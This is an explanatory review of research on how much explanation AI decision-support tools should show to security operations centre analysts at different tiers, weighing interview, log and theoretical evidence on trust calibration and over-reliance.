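# How much should an AI system explain? Explanation detail, calibrated trust and analyst roles

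## What explanation detail, calibrated trust and analyst roles mean

AI decision support is software that recommends an answer and leaves the decision to a person. Its users include doctors, loan officers and network security staff. Many of these systems attach an explanation to the recommendation, which may be a single sentence or several screens of evidence and technical data. A recommendation without an explanation gives the person nothing to check, but a long explanation takes time to read and can persuade a reader who has not followed it. *Explanation detail* means how much explanation a system shows with a recommendation, in length, number of factors or reasons listed, and technical depth.

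Network security is a useful test case because people who work in it make many quick decisions on a machine's advice. A *security operations centre* is a team that monitors an organisation's networks and investigates security alerts from detection software. Nearly all of these alerts are harmless. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) cites a measurement at one large centre where about one in ten thousand daily alerts was related to a real attack.

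Some alerts begin when an employee reports a suspicious email. The email may be phishing, a message that impersonates someone to get a password or a payment, or it may be ordinary mail that looked odd. *Announcing Public Preview* (cristinadagamah, 2025), a post on a Microsoft security blog, states that in most organisations more than 90% of these reports are false alarms. Without AI help, an analyst still has to open every reported email.

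### One phishing alert at four levels of detail

Suppose an employee in accounts reports an email that appears to come from a supplier, complains about an overdue invoice and has an attachment. An AI system labels the email phishing, and an analyst can accept or reject that verdict. The table shows four levels of detail the analyst might see on screen, each including everything in the levels above it.

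| Level | What it adds | What the analyst sees |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Verdict only | Phishing. Delete the message from all inboxes. |
| 1 | One-line reason | The sender's domain imitates a known supplier's and is three days old. |
| 2 | Timeline and supporting evidence | 09:02, the message reaches 14 inboxes. 09:10, two people open the attachment, which leads to a fake login page. 09:12, one of them types in a password. 09:26, an employee reports the message. Alongside: the domain's registration record and a screenshot of the login page. |
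| 3 | Factor weights and model information | Domain age +0.38; imitation of the supplier's name +0.27; attachment behaviour +0.21; urgent wording +0.08; earlier correspondence with the supplier −0.11. Model version, stated confidence of 93%, and the kinds of mail in its training data. |

The details are invented, but the layers resemble those of a commercial product. The phishing agent that cristinadagamah describes gives a plain-language reason for each verdict, citing factors such as sender reputation, message content and attachment behaviour. The analyst can then expand a set of cards to see a diagram of the agent's steps.

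Each level gives more detail than the last, but the kind of information also changes. Level 2 adds facts about the email and the network, such as the domain's registration date, which an analyst can check independently. Level 3 adds factor weights, which are facts about the model. A weight of +0.38 shows how strongly the domain's age pushed the software towards its verdict, not whether the email is phishing. If analysts make worse decisions at level 3 than at level 2, the cause may be the extra length or the different kind of information.

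### What tends to change along with the amount

Size is only one property of an explanation. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022), a review of how researchers evaluate explainable AI, distinguishes twelve, including compactness (size), correctness (how faithfully the explanation describes the model), context (how well it fits the user's needs and expertise) and composition (its format). The review also notes a tension between completeness, which means giving enough detail, and compactness, which avoids overwhelming the reader, so a designer who improves one may well make the other worse.

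Relevance is the easiest of these to confuse with amount. An extra line in the phishing alert might show that the attachment matches known malware, or that the message is 41 kilobytes long. Either adds one line of detail, but only the first helps. If the long version in an experiment consisted mostly of lines like the second, the experiment would show that irrelevant material does harm, which few people doubt.

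Correctness is harder to pin down, because an explanation can be wrong in two ways. The reason on the screen may be false (the domain is in fact ten years old), or it may be true but have played no part in the model's verdict. Longer explanations leave more room for both errors. Format can vary while the content stays the same, as when the same events appear as a timeline or as a paragraph. *Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do* (2025) tested visual, rule-based and verbal formats in tasks using Bayesian optimisation, a method for finding good settings with few trials. Across 213 participants, all three formats raised trust scores on a questionnaire compared with no explanation, and the scores did not differ significantly between formats. This suggests that giving an explanation can affect trust even when its format does not, though one study of one kind of task can't show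 that format never matters.

A system can display detail by default or only on request. Microsoft's documentation for its triage agent describes a card that shows the verdict and the key incriminating evidence; the analyst has to select a further option to see the steps behind the verdict. Designers call this *progressive disclosure*. A single alert therefore has at least three amounts of explanation: what the system can provide, what it displays, and what the analyst reads. An analyst who never opens the further detail is working near level 1, however much the system can provide. Analysts who do open it may have done so because the case was hard or because they doubted the verdict, so simply comparing them with those who didn't is a poor way to measure the effect of the extra detail.

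Whether an AI gives any explanation is also a separate question from how much it explains. Social psychologists studied this problem long before it came up in AI. As *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) recounts, Langer and colleagues proposed that people notice when a request comes without a reason, yet may accept a reason that contains no information. Such reasons are called *placebic*, after the placebo. Eiband, Buschek and colleagues tested the idea in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (2019), using a prototype that recommended food. Thirty people in a laboratory received no explanation, an empty one or a real one, and the empty explanations produced levels of perceived trust similar to the real ones. With only about ten people in each group, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference. Still, *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025), which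 used a software assistant that teaches chess, similarly argues that most explanations raise user satisfaction whatever their quality or correctness.

Explanations can also lower trust. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026) reports that, for software agents that choose actions from explicit beliefs, desires and intentions, full explanations lowered trust compared with none. Contrastive explanations, which cover only why the agent did one thing rather than a named alternative, produced higher trust than full ones, although participants did not consistently prefer them. The researchers speculate that full explanations lowered trust because they were too long or complex.

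For the phishing alert, moving from level 0 to level 1 may therefore have a different effect from moving to the higher levels. A trial that compares a bare verdict with the full level 3 display measures only the combined effect, so it could show no difference even if the one-line reason helped and the factor weights undid the benefit.

### Trust, reliance and delay

Much of the vocabulary for judging whether an explanation works comes from Lee and See's *Trust in automation* (2004), a review of research on how people come to depend on machines. Its examples predate today's AI. Pilots who trusted an autopilot failed to take over as it crashed their Airbus A320. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not step in when the navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills made the opposite mistake and rejected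 automated controllers that could have helped them. Lee and See concluded that designers should aim for *appropriate reliance*, because more trust is an improvement only where the machine is trustworthy.

Trust, in their account, is an attitude, the expectation that another agent, human or machine, will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. *Reliance* is behaviour, and with decision support it means acting on the system's advice. Beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. Workload, self-confidence and lack of time also affect whether trust leads to reliance. An analyst may doubt the phishing verdict but accept it because forty more alerts are waiting, or believe it but check it because the centre's rules require a check.

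*Reported trust*, what people say about their trust on a questionnaire, can differ from what they do. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, distinguish perceived trust from trust shown in behaviour, and argue that trust scores do not show whether people rely on AI appropriately. Behavioural records are also incomplete. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) points out that logs of conversations with language models record what users say next, but largely omit their private beliefs and later decisions.

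*Calibrated trust* is trust that matches how reliable the system is, both overall and from case to case. Suppose the phishing system is right on 95% of ordinary mail but only 65% of supplier invoices, and invoices make up a fifth of its work. Its overall accuracy is 89%. An analyst who expects it to be right about nine times in ten is close to the average but trusts it far too much on invoices. Lee and See use *calibration* for the match between trust and capability, *resolution* for how finely trust tracks differences in capability, and *specificity* for whether trust attaches to a particular function or moment instead of the whole system. An explanation is most useful if it improves trust case by case, since a plain accuracy figure could correct the average.

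Raees and Papangelis give the current definitions of the two kinds of failure that follow. *Over-reliance* is accepting wrong advice, and *under-reliance* is rejecting correct advice. Over-reliance can mean accepting a false alarm or overlooking a real attack, and the harm differs greatly between the two. If the supplier really has moved to a new domain, an analyst who accepts the phishing verdict deletes a genuine invoice. If the system labels an attack harmless and the analyst agrees, the attacker keeps a stolen password.

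To avoid both failures, a person needs *discrimination*, the ability to tell the system's right answers from its wrong ones. Agreeing with the system is not enough to show this ability, because someone who accepts every verdict from a system that is right 95% of the time will also be right 95% of the time without judging anything. Real attacks are rare among security alerts, so even a system that called every alert harmless would have very high accuracy.

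*Delay* is the extra time a decision takes because of the explanation, compared with the same verdict shown without one. Some delay is worthwhile, since two minutes with the registration record may save the genuine invoice. *Verification cost* is the time and effort a person needs to check whether a recommendation is right. An explanation that links to the registration record shortens the check, but one that gives a page of factor weights may lengthen it. Banstola, Irving and colleagues (2026), who built an AI assistant for a working security operations centre, state in *It is Not Yet Another Tool* that automation has no purpose if checking its output takes more effort than handling the case by hand.

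### The three analyst tiers

Security operations centres commonly divide their analysts into three tiers. *Tier-1 analysts* sort incoming alerts, *Tier-2 analysts* investigate the incidents that Tier 1 escalates, and *Tier-3 analysts* hunt for threats that no alert has caught. The survey *Large Language Models for Security Operations Centers* (2025) adds that the tiers also reflect experience, with juniors often at Tier 1, and counts managers as a fourth tier.

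Analysts at each tier have different questions about the phishing email. A Tier-1 analyst wants to know whether it is phishing and whether to pass it on. A Tier-2 analyst investigates the account of the person who typed in a password at 09:12, to find out what the attacker has done with it since and which other machines it has touched. A Tier-3 analyst might search old mail for the same trick under other names, then ask why the existing detection rules missed it. A plausible guess is that a line of explanation is enough for sorting, a timeline suits the investigation, and information about the model interests the person who adjusts the rules, but analysts may not decide better when they get these.

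Tier-1 work is also more complicated than sorting alerts. Banstola and colleagues did their fieldwork at a university centre, where two of them worked regular shifts as Tier-1 analysts. They spent much of each shift copying values between browser tabs and waiting for results, and only a small part judging alerts. Those judgments drew on written procedures and local knowledge of the university's systems and users. Analysts who handled the same type of alert reached the same conclusion in different ways and preferred different levels of detail. If preferences vary that much within one tier at one site, a single setting per tier will suit some analysts badly.

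A role combines a task with a level of experience, a degree of time pressure and a set of permissions to see data. Microsoft, for example, requires anyone who views its triage agent's results to hold at least the same permissions as the agent, which for email alerts include the right to read message content. An analyst without that right cannot check level 2 evidence. So if Tier-3 analysts did better with the longest explanation, the cause might be their expertise, lower time pressure or their access to the raw logs. If it was time pressure, giving a Tier-1 analyst more time might help as much as promoting them. Existing research offers little help in separating these causes because it has mostly studied people other than analysts. Of the 22 experiments on appropriate reliance that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 tested novices.

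This report tests a claim from *Too Much to Trust?* (Rastogi, Pant and colleagues, 2025), a study of security analysts. The claim is that each role has a level of explanation detail at which trust is best calibrated, and that analysts are skeptical when given less detail and confused and slower when given more.

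## Interviews, surveys and workplace observation: the claim of a best level for each role

The idea that each tier of analyst has its own best amount of explanation comes from analysts' descriptions of what they want. Rastogi and colleagues collected such descriptions over three months, through an online survey and then video interviews. They used the responses to develop CORTEX, a design for alert screens that show each tier a different amount of explanation. They posted the paper in March 2025 and revised it that July. The revision bears the name of the ACM CCS security conference, held in October 2025, but the dblp bibliography's list of the proceedings, *32nd CCS 2025* (2025), does not include it, so the paper is best treated as a preprint.

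### The survey, the interviews and the CORTEX design

The survey drew 248 responses from people with at least a year's experience in a security operations centre. It took 15 to 20 minutes and covered their jobs, their tools and their first steps after an alert. Respondents also looked at screenshots of two dashboards with feature weights, confidence scores and attack timelines, and picked the formats they found most useful or trustworthy. The researchers recruited through professional forums and contacts, and asked respondents to pass the invitation on. They acknowledge that this method may over-represent well-connected people.

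They then interviewed 24 analysts: nine from Tier 1, eleven from Tier 2 and four from Tier 3. The interviews averaged 34 minutes and covered how analysts check an alert, what information they lack, and which kinds of explanation raise their confidence. Some interviewees also judged sample explanations that an OpenAI model had written for realistic alerts. The researchers did not ask anyone in either stage to accept or reject a verdict that might be wrong.

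During triage, the quick first sorting of alerts, analysts said they wanted a short summary, hard evidence such as a known malicious domain, and a recommended next step. One complained that deep explanations of the algorithm slowed them down. Few mentioned using charts of feature weights in real time. A bare confidence score did not satisfy them either. A manager at roughly Tier-3 level wanted to know how the software had arrived at its percentage. Rastogi and colleagues use the term *explanation friction* for the trouble caused by an explanation that does not fit the work, either because it is too wordy for the moment or leaves out the context.

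CORTEX is meant to reduce that friction through progressive disclosure. The software sets how much detail to show based on the analyst's tier, the severity of the alert and the stage of the investigation, and the analyst can open more. The paper's example is a phishing email sent to a finance department.

| Tier | Number interviewed | What they said they wanted | What the CORTEX example shows |
|---|---|---|---|
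| Tier 1 | 9 | Short summaries, signs of known attacks, a recommended action | A label, a threat score of 91 out of 100, a brief summary, and an instruction to isolate the device |
| Tier 2 | 11 | A causal story that links alerts across systems | A timeline (received 08:32, opened 08:34, malicious macro run 08:35), the importance of the machine, and the reason for the detection |
| Tier 3 | 4 | The model's workings, its uncertainty and its behaviour over time | Feature weights, the type of model and its training data, and codes from a public catalogue of attack techniques |

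CORTEX also includes a module that records which panels analysts open and adjusts the default view to match. This could reinforce bad habits. If a tired analyst stopped opening the evidence, for example, the module would start hiding it by default.

### Where the curve comes from

The paper's best-known figure, the *Trust-Explainability curve*, is a single hump. The horizontal axis is explanation complexity, without units, and the vertical axis is trust from 1 to 5. The line climbs to a peak and then falls into a region labelled "Overload zone?", question mark included. Rastogi and colleagues made it in four steps:

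1. They cut each interview transcript into short statements about trust in AI alerts and about details that the analyst found helpful or overwhelming.
2. They labelled the statements for trust (low or high) and for the explanation involved (minimal or detailed).
3. They built a table that set levels of complexity (low, medium and high) against average trust scores.
4. They plotted those averages as what they call a conceptual curve.

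The scores are therefore the researchers' interpretations of what people said. In the paper's example, an analyst says they would trust a system that summarised the threat quickly. The researchers coded this analyst as having high trust at moderate complexity and low trust at extreme detail. The quoted remark does not mention extreme detail, so the researchers must have based the low rating on something else the analyst said or on their own inference.

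The labels come from reflexive thematic analysis, in which researchers interpret interviews together and do not try to show that independent coders would agree. This is a respectable way to find themes, but averaging scores is different. One coder might score a statement as 3 and another as 4, and differences of that size can make a hump in a curve drawn through three averages appear or vanish.

An appendix prints some of the underlying scores, this time out of 10. It has two entries from each of ten analysts. The mean is 4.75 at low complexity, 6.5 at medium and 8.3 at high, so trust rises steadily with complexity. It also rises for each analyst, by an average of two points from low to medium and two from medium to high.

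According to the appendix, some data were omitted for lack of space, and those scores may show the fall in trust. But no analyst in the printed table has a score at all three levels. Four have low and medium scores and six have medium and high, so the table can't show any one analyst's trust rising and then falling.

The complexity labels are also hard to follow. Several analysts praised the box that lists immediate actions, which is about as simple as an explanation gets, but the table puts this praise under medium complexity for three of them and high complexity for three others. One low-complexity entry, with a trust score of 5, comes from an analyst who complained about not having permission to see deeper explanations. That complaint is about access and gives little evidence of how much the analyst would trust a short explanation.

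Even a well-measured hump would not show where trust is best *calibrated*. The vertical axis is the amount of trust, so the peak marks the explanation that analysts trust most, and the curve contains no information about when the system was right. If the system is wrong on four supplier invoices in ten, the explanation that makes analysts trust its verdicts most may be the most dangerous. Rastogi and colleagues say that CORTEX should produce appropriate trust, but they use the curve as the guide to it.

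The rising side of the curve has better support than the falling side. Analysts said they were uneasy about acting on a verdict with no reason, and other interviews agree. For the falling side, most of the quoted remarks are about time and attention: analysts skip long text during triage, or look at other things first. An analyst who skips a chart may still trust the system completely. The paper does report that some interviewees thought verbose or obscure justifications might make them doubt the system. This is the effect that would produce the falling side, but the interviewees were predicting their own reactions.

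### One curve for three tiers

To support the claim about roles, the figure would need at least three curves with peaks in different places, but it has only one. Rastogi and colleagues write that each analyst's "sweet spot" varies by experience and role, and the preferences in the table above fit that, but they plot no scores by tier. Such a plot would have meant little anyway with four Tier-3 interviewees, since one person with a strong interest in model internals would make up a quarter of that tier's sample.

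Some of the interview material suggests that factors other than tier affect how much explanation analysts need. Several participants with more than three years' experience found step-by-step guidance and basic descriptions of attacks less relevant to them, but thought these could be invaluable to newcomers. One liked the idea of a dashboard that would talk to junior staff like a colleague. On this evidence, juniors need more of a certain kind of explanation than veterans do, which conflicts with a design that gives Tier 1 the shortest screen. Both could be right if juniors need more teaching and senior analysts need more technical depth, but then a single scale of complexity cannot describe both needs.

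Timing is the other possible explanation for the difference between tiers. Participants repeatedly described skipping long output in urgent phases and looking for detail later, when they were writing reports or doing forensic work. The same person wanted different amounts of detail an hour apart. Tier 1 analysts may prefer short explanations simply because they spend most of their day in the urgent phase.

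### The pilot

Rastogi and colleagues also report a small trial in a simulated security centre. Analysts triaged ten alerts using two interfaces, one with basic explanations and one with CORTEX's tiered views. Triage took an average of 4.1 minutes per alert with the basic interface and 3.3 minutes with CORTEX. Average scores on NASA-TLX, a standard questionnaire on mental workload, were 18% lower with CORTEX. Participants' trust matched the model's confidence 82% of the time with CORTEX and 64% of the time with the basic interface.

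These are the only figures in the paper that come from people working through alerts, and they favour the design. But neither the main text nor the appendix gives the number of analysts, their tiers or the spread of their results. It is also unclear whether the same people used both interfaces. If they did and everyone used CORTEX second, practice could account for some of the time saved. The comparison also can't identify a best level of explanation, because that would require testing at least three levels and it covers only two interfaces.

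The trust figure needs care because an analyst's trust can match the model's confidence even when the model is wrong. Suppose the model is highly confident about eight of ten alerts and right on six of them, and unsure about the other two and right on one. One analyst accepts the eight confident verdicts and rejects the two unsure ones. Her trust matches the model's confidence on all ten alerts, but she has accepted two wrong verdicts and rejected a correct one, so only seven of her decisions are right. A colleague checks the evidence, rejects the two confident verdicts that are wrong, and otherwise makes the same decisions. His trust matches the model's confidence on only eight alerts, but nine of his decisions are right.

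The better analyst scores lower on the pilot's measure. The measure would be a fair proxy for calibrated trust if the model's confidence reliably tracked its accuracy, but the paper doesn't report how often the model was right at each level of confidence. Even if the model's confidence were reliable, the measure would not show whether explanations help people spot the model's confident errors, which is the help they need most. The paper also doesn't report how accurate the analysts' decisions were, so the rise from 64% to 82% could reflect better judgement or greater deference.

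### Accepting less accurate output

According to the study's abstract, participants were consistently willing to accept the AI's output, even where it was less accurate, if the explanation seemed relevant and was backed by evidence. One analyst quoted in the paper reasoned that extra information that was right 60% of the time could still save time about 60% of the time, and that users would learn from experience when the tool failed.

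That can be sensible. Suppose an investigation takes ten minutes by hand, and the analyst checks the AI's suggestion first. If the suggestion is wrong, the analyst still has to do the ten minutes of manual work. With a suggestion that is right 60% of the time, the expected total is the checking time plus four minutes, so the tool saves time on average when the check takes less than six. An explanation that points to the right log entry could cut the check to one minute, and then a mediocre tool with good evidence may well be worth more than an accurate one that offers none.

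The arithmetic assumes that the check catches the errors. An explanation that *seems* relevant can make the check feel unnecessary, and then willingness to accept weak output becomes over-reliance. In the phishing case, the domain's age is relevant, true and supported by a record, but the verdict may still be wrong. We cannot tell from Rastogi and colleagues' interviews whether analysts accept weak output because it is easy to verify or because it reads well. The finding is also about what people say they would accept. Still, it is a useful warning against treating acceptance as a sign of a good explanation.

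### What other interviews found

Eriksson and Grov (2022), in *Towards XAI in the SOC*, interviewed ten people who worked in or supported one security operations centre, most of them with a master's degree. The interviewers asked about SHAP and LIME, two common methods for estimating how much each input contributed to a model's output. LIME makes many small changes to the case being explained, records how the output changes, and fits a simple model to the results. SHAP replaces different combinations of inputs with random values and averages each input's effect.

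The interviewees compared two kinds of alert for a network scan, in which an intruder probes for openings. One came from a hand-written rule that fires when a single address sends more than 50 connection requests in a second. The other came from a neural network and was shown first without an explanation, then with the three most influential features according to LIME or SHAP, a summary of the training data and a note on how to read the scores. The participants found the rule easy to understand. They thought the neural network's alert gave a better overview of the data but required more knowledge and provided too little explanation to support a decision. They did not think either alert was faster to analyze.

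Eriksson and Grov began with the idea of hiding as much of the machine learning as possible and translating the rest into terms that analysts already use. To their surprise, many interviewees wanted to understand the model behind the score, and wanted more information about it than SHAP and LIME supplied. One said the two methods drew attention to features the interviewee would never have thought to check, which sped up the work.

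Rastogi and colleagues' analysts, by contrast, mostly wanted the model's workings kept out of the way, but the two groups were answering different questions. A researcher asked Eriksson and Grov's participants how two alerts compared, with no queue of other alerts waiting, which gave them room to be curious. They were also highly educated, came from one organisation and looked at one kind of attack. If the amount of detail people want depends this much on the interview setting, it is risky to infer a best level from any one set of interviews.

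For *How do Cybersecurity Professionals Calibrate Trust and Justification with AI Under Infobesity*, Singh and Mulgund (2025) interviewed twelve people, including threat intelligence analysts (who study attackers and their methods), engineers who build detection systems, and chief information security officers. They use the term *explanation load* for the work that AI explanations create. Staff who once read raw alerts now have to interpret and check confidence scores, highlighted features and records of where the data came from. *AI in cybersecurity shifts the burden from alerts to explanations*, the University at Buffalo's account of Singh's research based on 32 interviews, describes analysts dealing with fewer cases, each with a lot of supporting material.

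Explanation load resembles the right-hand side of the hump and independently supports the idea that detail has drawbacks. Singh and Mulgund also describe trust as moving in cycles between deference and scepticism, which makes the curve harder to draw. An analyst misled by a bad verdict on Monday may want every piece of evidence on Tuesday and be back to skimming by Friday. In that case, a best level measured on any one day would be out of date within the week.

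They also found that people override the AI partly because they expect later scrutiny. In the Buffalo account, practitioners similarly ask whether a finding is convincing enough to act on and whether they could defend the action afterwards. A long explanation that doesn't improve a decision may still help someone defend it. Rastogi and colleagues' material contains some hints of this too. Their pilot participant liked having evidence in reserve for justification, and senior staff wanted a record of which model had produced an explanation and when. An analyst who asks for more detail may want it for an audit, and a study that counts only correct decisions would not measure that benefit.

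### What analysts open at work

With logs of real work, researchers don't have to rely on what people say they would do. Nyre-Yu, Morris and colleagues (2022), in *Explainable AI in Cybersecurity Operations*, added an explanation tool to the software of a working team of eleven analysts and recorded who used it. An AI model was already classifying files such as PDFs as malicious or benign. The tool used red and green bars to show the ten features that had most influenced each verdict. The researchers, from Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, expected the tool to settle analysts' doubts and speed up their work.

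The researchers logged 36 days before the tool arrived and 43 days after. Over both periods, the model triggered 2,834 alerts, and the analysts promoted 17 of them to "events" that deserved deeper investigation. The analysts opened the older explanation display in two of the nine events before the change and the new one in two of the eight events after it. The researchers had also planned to measure trust with a questionnaire, but only one of the eleven analysts filled it in.

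Agreement with the model did not change either, but it had little room to change. Analysts agreed with the model in 15 of the 16 events where it gave a definite verdict, and the other event was still open. Events in which someone opened an explanation stayed open for an average of 85 minutes before the change and 724 minutes after. These averages are no more helpful, because each covers only two events and one of the later events had stayed open for almost a day.

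Analysts neglected the tool partly because it was in a folding menu in a secondary program, away from the main screen. Some said they had not used it because they had missed the training day. Nyre-Yu and colleagues think the larger reason was the job itself. The analysts had several detection systems, which often contradicted one another, and they could inspect the suspicious file directly. That was faster than working out why one system had classified the file as it did.

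The analysts Rastogi and colleagues interviewed said they would skip feature weights when an alert first came in, and Nyre-Yu and colleagues' logs show that analysts rarely opened them. The logs make the interview statement more believable for this kind of content and work. They do not show that the analysts were right to skip the weights, because the published log records whether analysts agreed with the model but not whether the model was correct.

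The Sandia researchers then found people who did want the detail. They interviewed three *model maintainers*, specialists who look for the model's mistakes, decide which files to add to its training data and retrain it. All three wanted a confidence figure, which the tool lacked. Showing only the top ten features could also mislead, since they accounted for a small part of the verdict, so the researchers suggested adding the total number of features and the overall weight on each side. The researchers warn against generalising from three people at one organisation. But the case suggests why CORTEX's interviewees linked model internals with Tier 3, whose duties include refining detection rules. People may need this detail because they maintain the software. At Sandia's site a largely separate group did that work, so a senior threat hunter who never retrains a model might have no more use for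 feature weights than a newcomer has.

Logs record what people opened but not why. Researchers can learn some of the reasons by sitting with the team. For *Non Disruptive Disruption*, two graduate students spent six months inside a corporate security centre, starting with a demonstration of an incident-response tool based on a language model and then observing and taking part in the work. Banstola and colleagues did the same kind of fieldwork. Long stays can reveal that an analyst ignores a panel because it loads slowly, or because a colleague at the next desk knows the answer. But each stay covers only one workplace, and researchers can't see what the same analyst would have done with a different screen.

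Interviews and workplace observation both depend on analysts knowing their own reasons. *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?* (Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese, 2026) reports a real-world study of this question. It matters for the claim that each role has a best level of explanation detail, because an analyst who closes a familiar alarm out of habit may not know which fact settled it, and so cannot reliably tell an interviewer which facts a screen should show. A think-aloud session, in which the analyst talks while working through an alert, gets closer to the moment of decision, but talking slows people down and may make them more careful than usual.

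### Using preferences as hypotheses

Interviews are good evidence that a problem or a need exists. If several analysts say they cannot see how an alert relates to others, no experiment is needed to establish that the screen lacks something they look for. Preferences also matter because an explanation cannot help people who don't open it. But preferences are weak evidence about which amount of explanation leads to the best decisions, and they may even be misleading. In some experiments, people have performed best with the aids they liked least.

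The best argument for the interviews is that they help researchers choose which explanations to test, since a trial can compare only a few. A researcher who had never spoken to an analyst might spend the whole budget comparing explanations that show five feature weights with ones that show ten, when analysts would have said that they look at neither. Controlled studies of security interfaces have begun. For example, *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (2026) compares styles of explanation.

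Rastogi and colleagues suggest several factors that could determine how much detail works best, including some that compete with their own account. If the deciding factor is tier, a Tier-3 analyst should judge alerts best with the full technical view, whatever the task. If it is urgency, the same analyst should do better with the short version when working through a Tier-1 queue, but want the long version when writing the report after the shift. If it is experience, a newcomer should gain more than a veteran at the same tier from the passages that teach. If detail is mainly useful for defending decisions afterwards, the long version should improve the written justification without changing accuracy. All four accounts fit what analysts have said in interviews so far.

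## Theory: when a best amount of explanation should exist

Every account from the interviews assumes that extra detail helps up to a point, then stops helping or does harm. Research in psychology, economics and computer science suggests how this could happen. Detail can make a recommendation easier to check, but it can also demand more attention than the reader has, or make a system look competent regardless of the explanation's content. An *interior optimum*, a best level between the least and most detail, exists only under certain combinations of these effects.

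### The cost of checking

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023) treats over-reliance as a choice. A person who receives a recommendation can do the task alone, check the recommendation, or accept it unchecked. People weigh the effort of each option against its likely reward, often without noticing. Accepting takes almost no effort, so people tend to do it unless checking is easy or a mistake would have serious consequences. For example, few people use a suggested auto-reply for an important email to their boss.

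This would explain why explanations have often failed to reduce over-reliance. In one earlier experiment, people answered reading-comprehension questions with an AI's help, and reading the AI's explanation took about as much effort as reading the passage, so they had little reason to check the explanation. The theory predicts that explanations reduce over-reliance more when the task is harder and when the explanation is easier to understand. The researchers' maze experiments supported both predictions.

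Extra detail can make verification easier, as the registration record does, or harder, as factor weights may, so neither prediction is about length. Vasconcelos told Stanford HAI, in *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* (2023), that developers have few explanation techniques that people can check with much less work than doing the task by hand.

Fok and Weld (2023) go further in *In Search of Verifiability*, arguing that explanations improve decisions only to the extent that they let a person verify the answer. Finding a way through a maze takes a search, but anyone can check whether a line drawn through it crosses a wall. If it does, that route is wrong, but a good route may still exist. Similarly, an analyst who finds that the domain is ten years old has disproved the stated reason for the phishing verdict, but the email may still be phishing.

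Fok and Weld also propose a variation in which the AI says which of three exits has the shortest route. They expect that drawing only the route to the recommended exit would help little, whereas drawing the shortest routes to all three would let people compare them. If they are right, the benefit of detail can appear suddenly, once the explanation contains everything people need to check the AI's answer. Researchers who tested only explanations with one or two routes might then conclude that adding detail doesn't help.

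### Limits on attention

Cognitive load theory, which the psychologist John Sweller introduced in 1988 to improve teaching, explains how too much detail could do harm. *The Cognitive Divergence* (2026) summarises its three kinds of load. Intrinsic load comes from the difficulty of the material, extraneous load from how it is presented, and germane load from the work of turning it into lasting knowledge. When their total exceeds working memory capacity, people process information less well. An overloaded analyst may therefore take longer and miss an error that a shorter explanation would have revealed.

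The number of items on the screen is a poor guide to this load. As *Measuring algorithmic interpretability* (2022) explains, a learned pattern, called a schema, takes up one place in working memory however complex it is. A veteran may see a lookalike domain, a fake login page and a typed password as one familiar attack, while a newcomer has to hold three facts in mind and work out how they fit together. The best level of explanation could therefore differ between analyst tiers because of experience. But experience with attacks doesn't give anyone a schema for factor weights. The people most likely to have one are those who maintain the model, like the specialists at Sandia who wanted more of this detail.

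Better editing can also reduce the reader's workload. *An Information Bottleneck Characterization of the Understanding-Workload Tradeoff in Human-Centered Explainable AI* (2023) connects the problem to a theory of compression, in which a good summary discards as much as possible while keeping what matters for its purpose. For example, a timeline that lists 14 deliveries of the same email separately is longer than one that groups them, but no more useful for judging the verdict.

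*Human and machine* (Boyaci, Canyakmaz and de Véricourt, 2020) models a person with limited attention who receives accurate but sometimes incomplete information from a machine. In this model, the machine's input always improves overall accuracy, but it can also increase the person's mental effort when they are most stretched by time pressure or multitasking. Triage analysts are in that position for most of a shift. The model also assumes that absorbing the machine's input takes no effort, which is reasonable for a one-word verdict but unrealistic for three screens of explanation.

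### Explanation as a sign of competence

Many readers never examine an explanation closely enough for it to overload them. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, argue that people form a general impression of when to follow the system and seldom analyse each recommendation. They take the presence of an explanation as a "general signal of competence". If so, more detail could make people more likely to accept advice whether it is right or wrong.

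Research on persuasion suggests why length might strengthen the signal. Wood, Kallgren and Priesler (1985), in *Access to attitude relevant information in memory as a determinant of persuasion*, propose that people who have usually met strong arguments in long messages may learn to treat length as a sign of strength. They cite an experiment by Petty and Cacioppo in which people who seemed to be using such shortcuts agreed more with nine arguments than with three. But the effect is not dependable. *Relationship between Involvement in an Issue and Number of Arguments*, which also compared nine arguments with three and gave some students a personal stake by letting them vote on their final exam questions, found no significant main effect.

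Evidence from AI is also mixed. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, found that longer explanations made people more confident in a language model's answers even when the answers were no more accurate. In *Evaluating the Explainability of Attributes and Prototypes for a Medical Classification Model* (2024), participants were fairly confident in correct outputs whatever the explanation, but their confidence in wrong outputs tended to rise with more explanation. This pattern is the most harmful because only the errors gain confidence. By contrast, *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust* (2019) found no condition in which an explanation raised reported trust, and with the most accurate classifier, explanations lowered it.

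Treating an explanation as a sign of quality can be rational. In *Beyond the Black Box*, by Boyacı, Canyakmaz and de Véricourt, a person is unsure whether a machine is good or bad and takes a high-quality explanation as evidence that it is good. Let μ be the chance that an email is phishing before the machine gives its verdict, and θ the chance that the machine is good, given its verdict and explanation. A good machine's positive verdict is always right in the formula, and a bad machine's verdict carries no information. The chance of phishing is then:

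μ(1 − θ) + θ

If μ is 10% and a plain verdict leaves θ at 50%, the chance is 55%. If a polished explanation raises θ to 80%, the chance rises to 82%, although the analyst has learned nothing more about the email. This increase is justified if good machines give better explanations. If a language model writes equally polished text for good and bad verdicts, the extra confidence is a mistake.

### Why the content has to differ between right and wrong advice

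Even if the analyst reads the explanation carefully, it can help her tell right verdicts from wrong ones only if its content tends to differ between the two.

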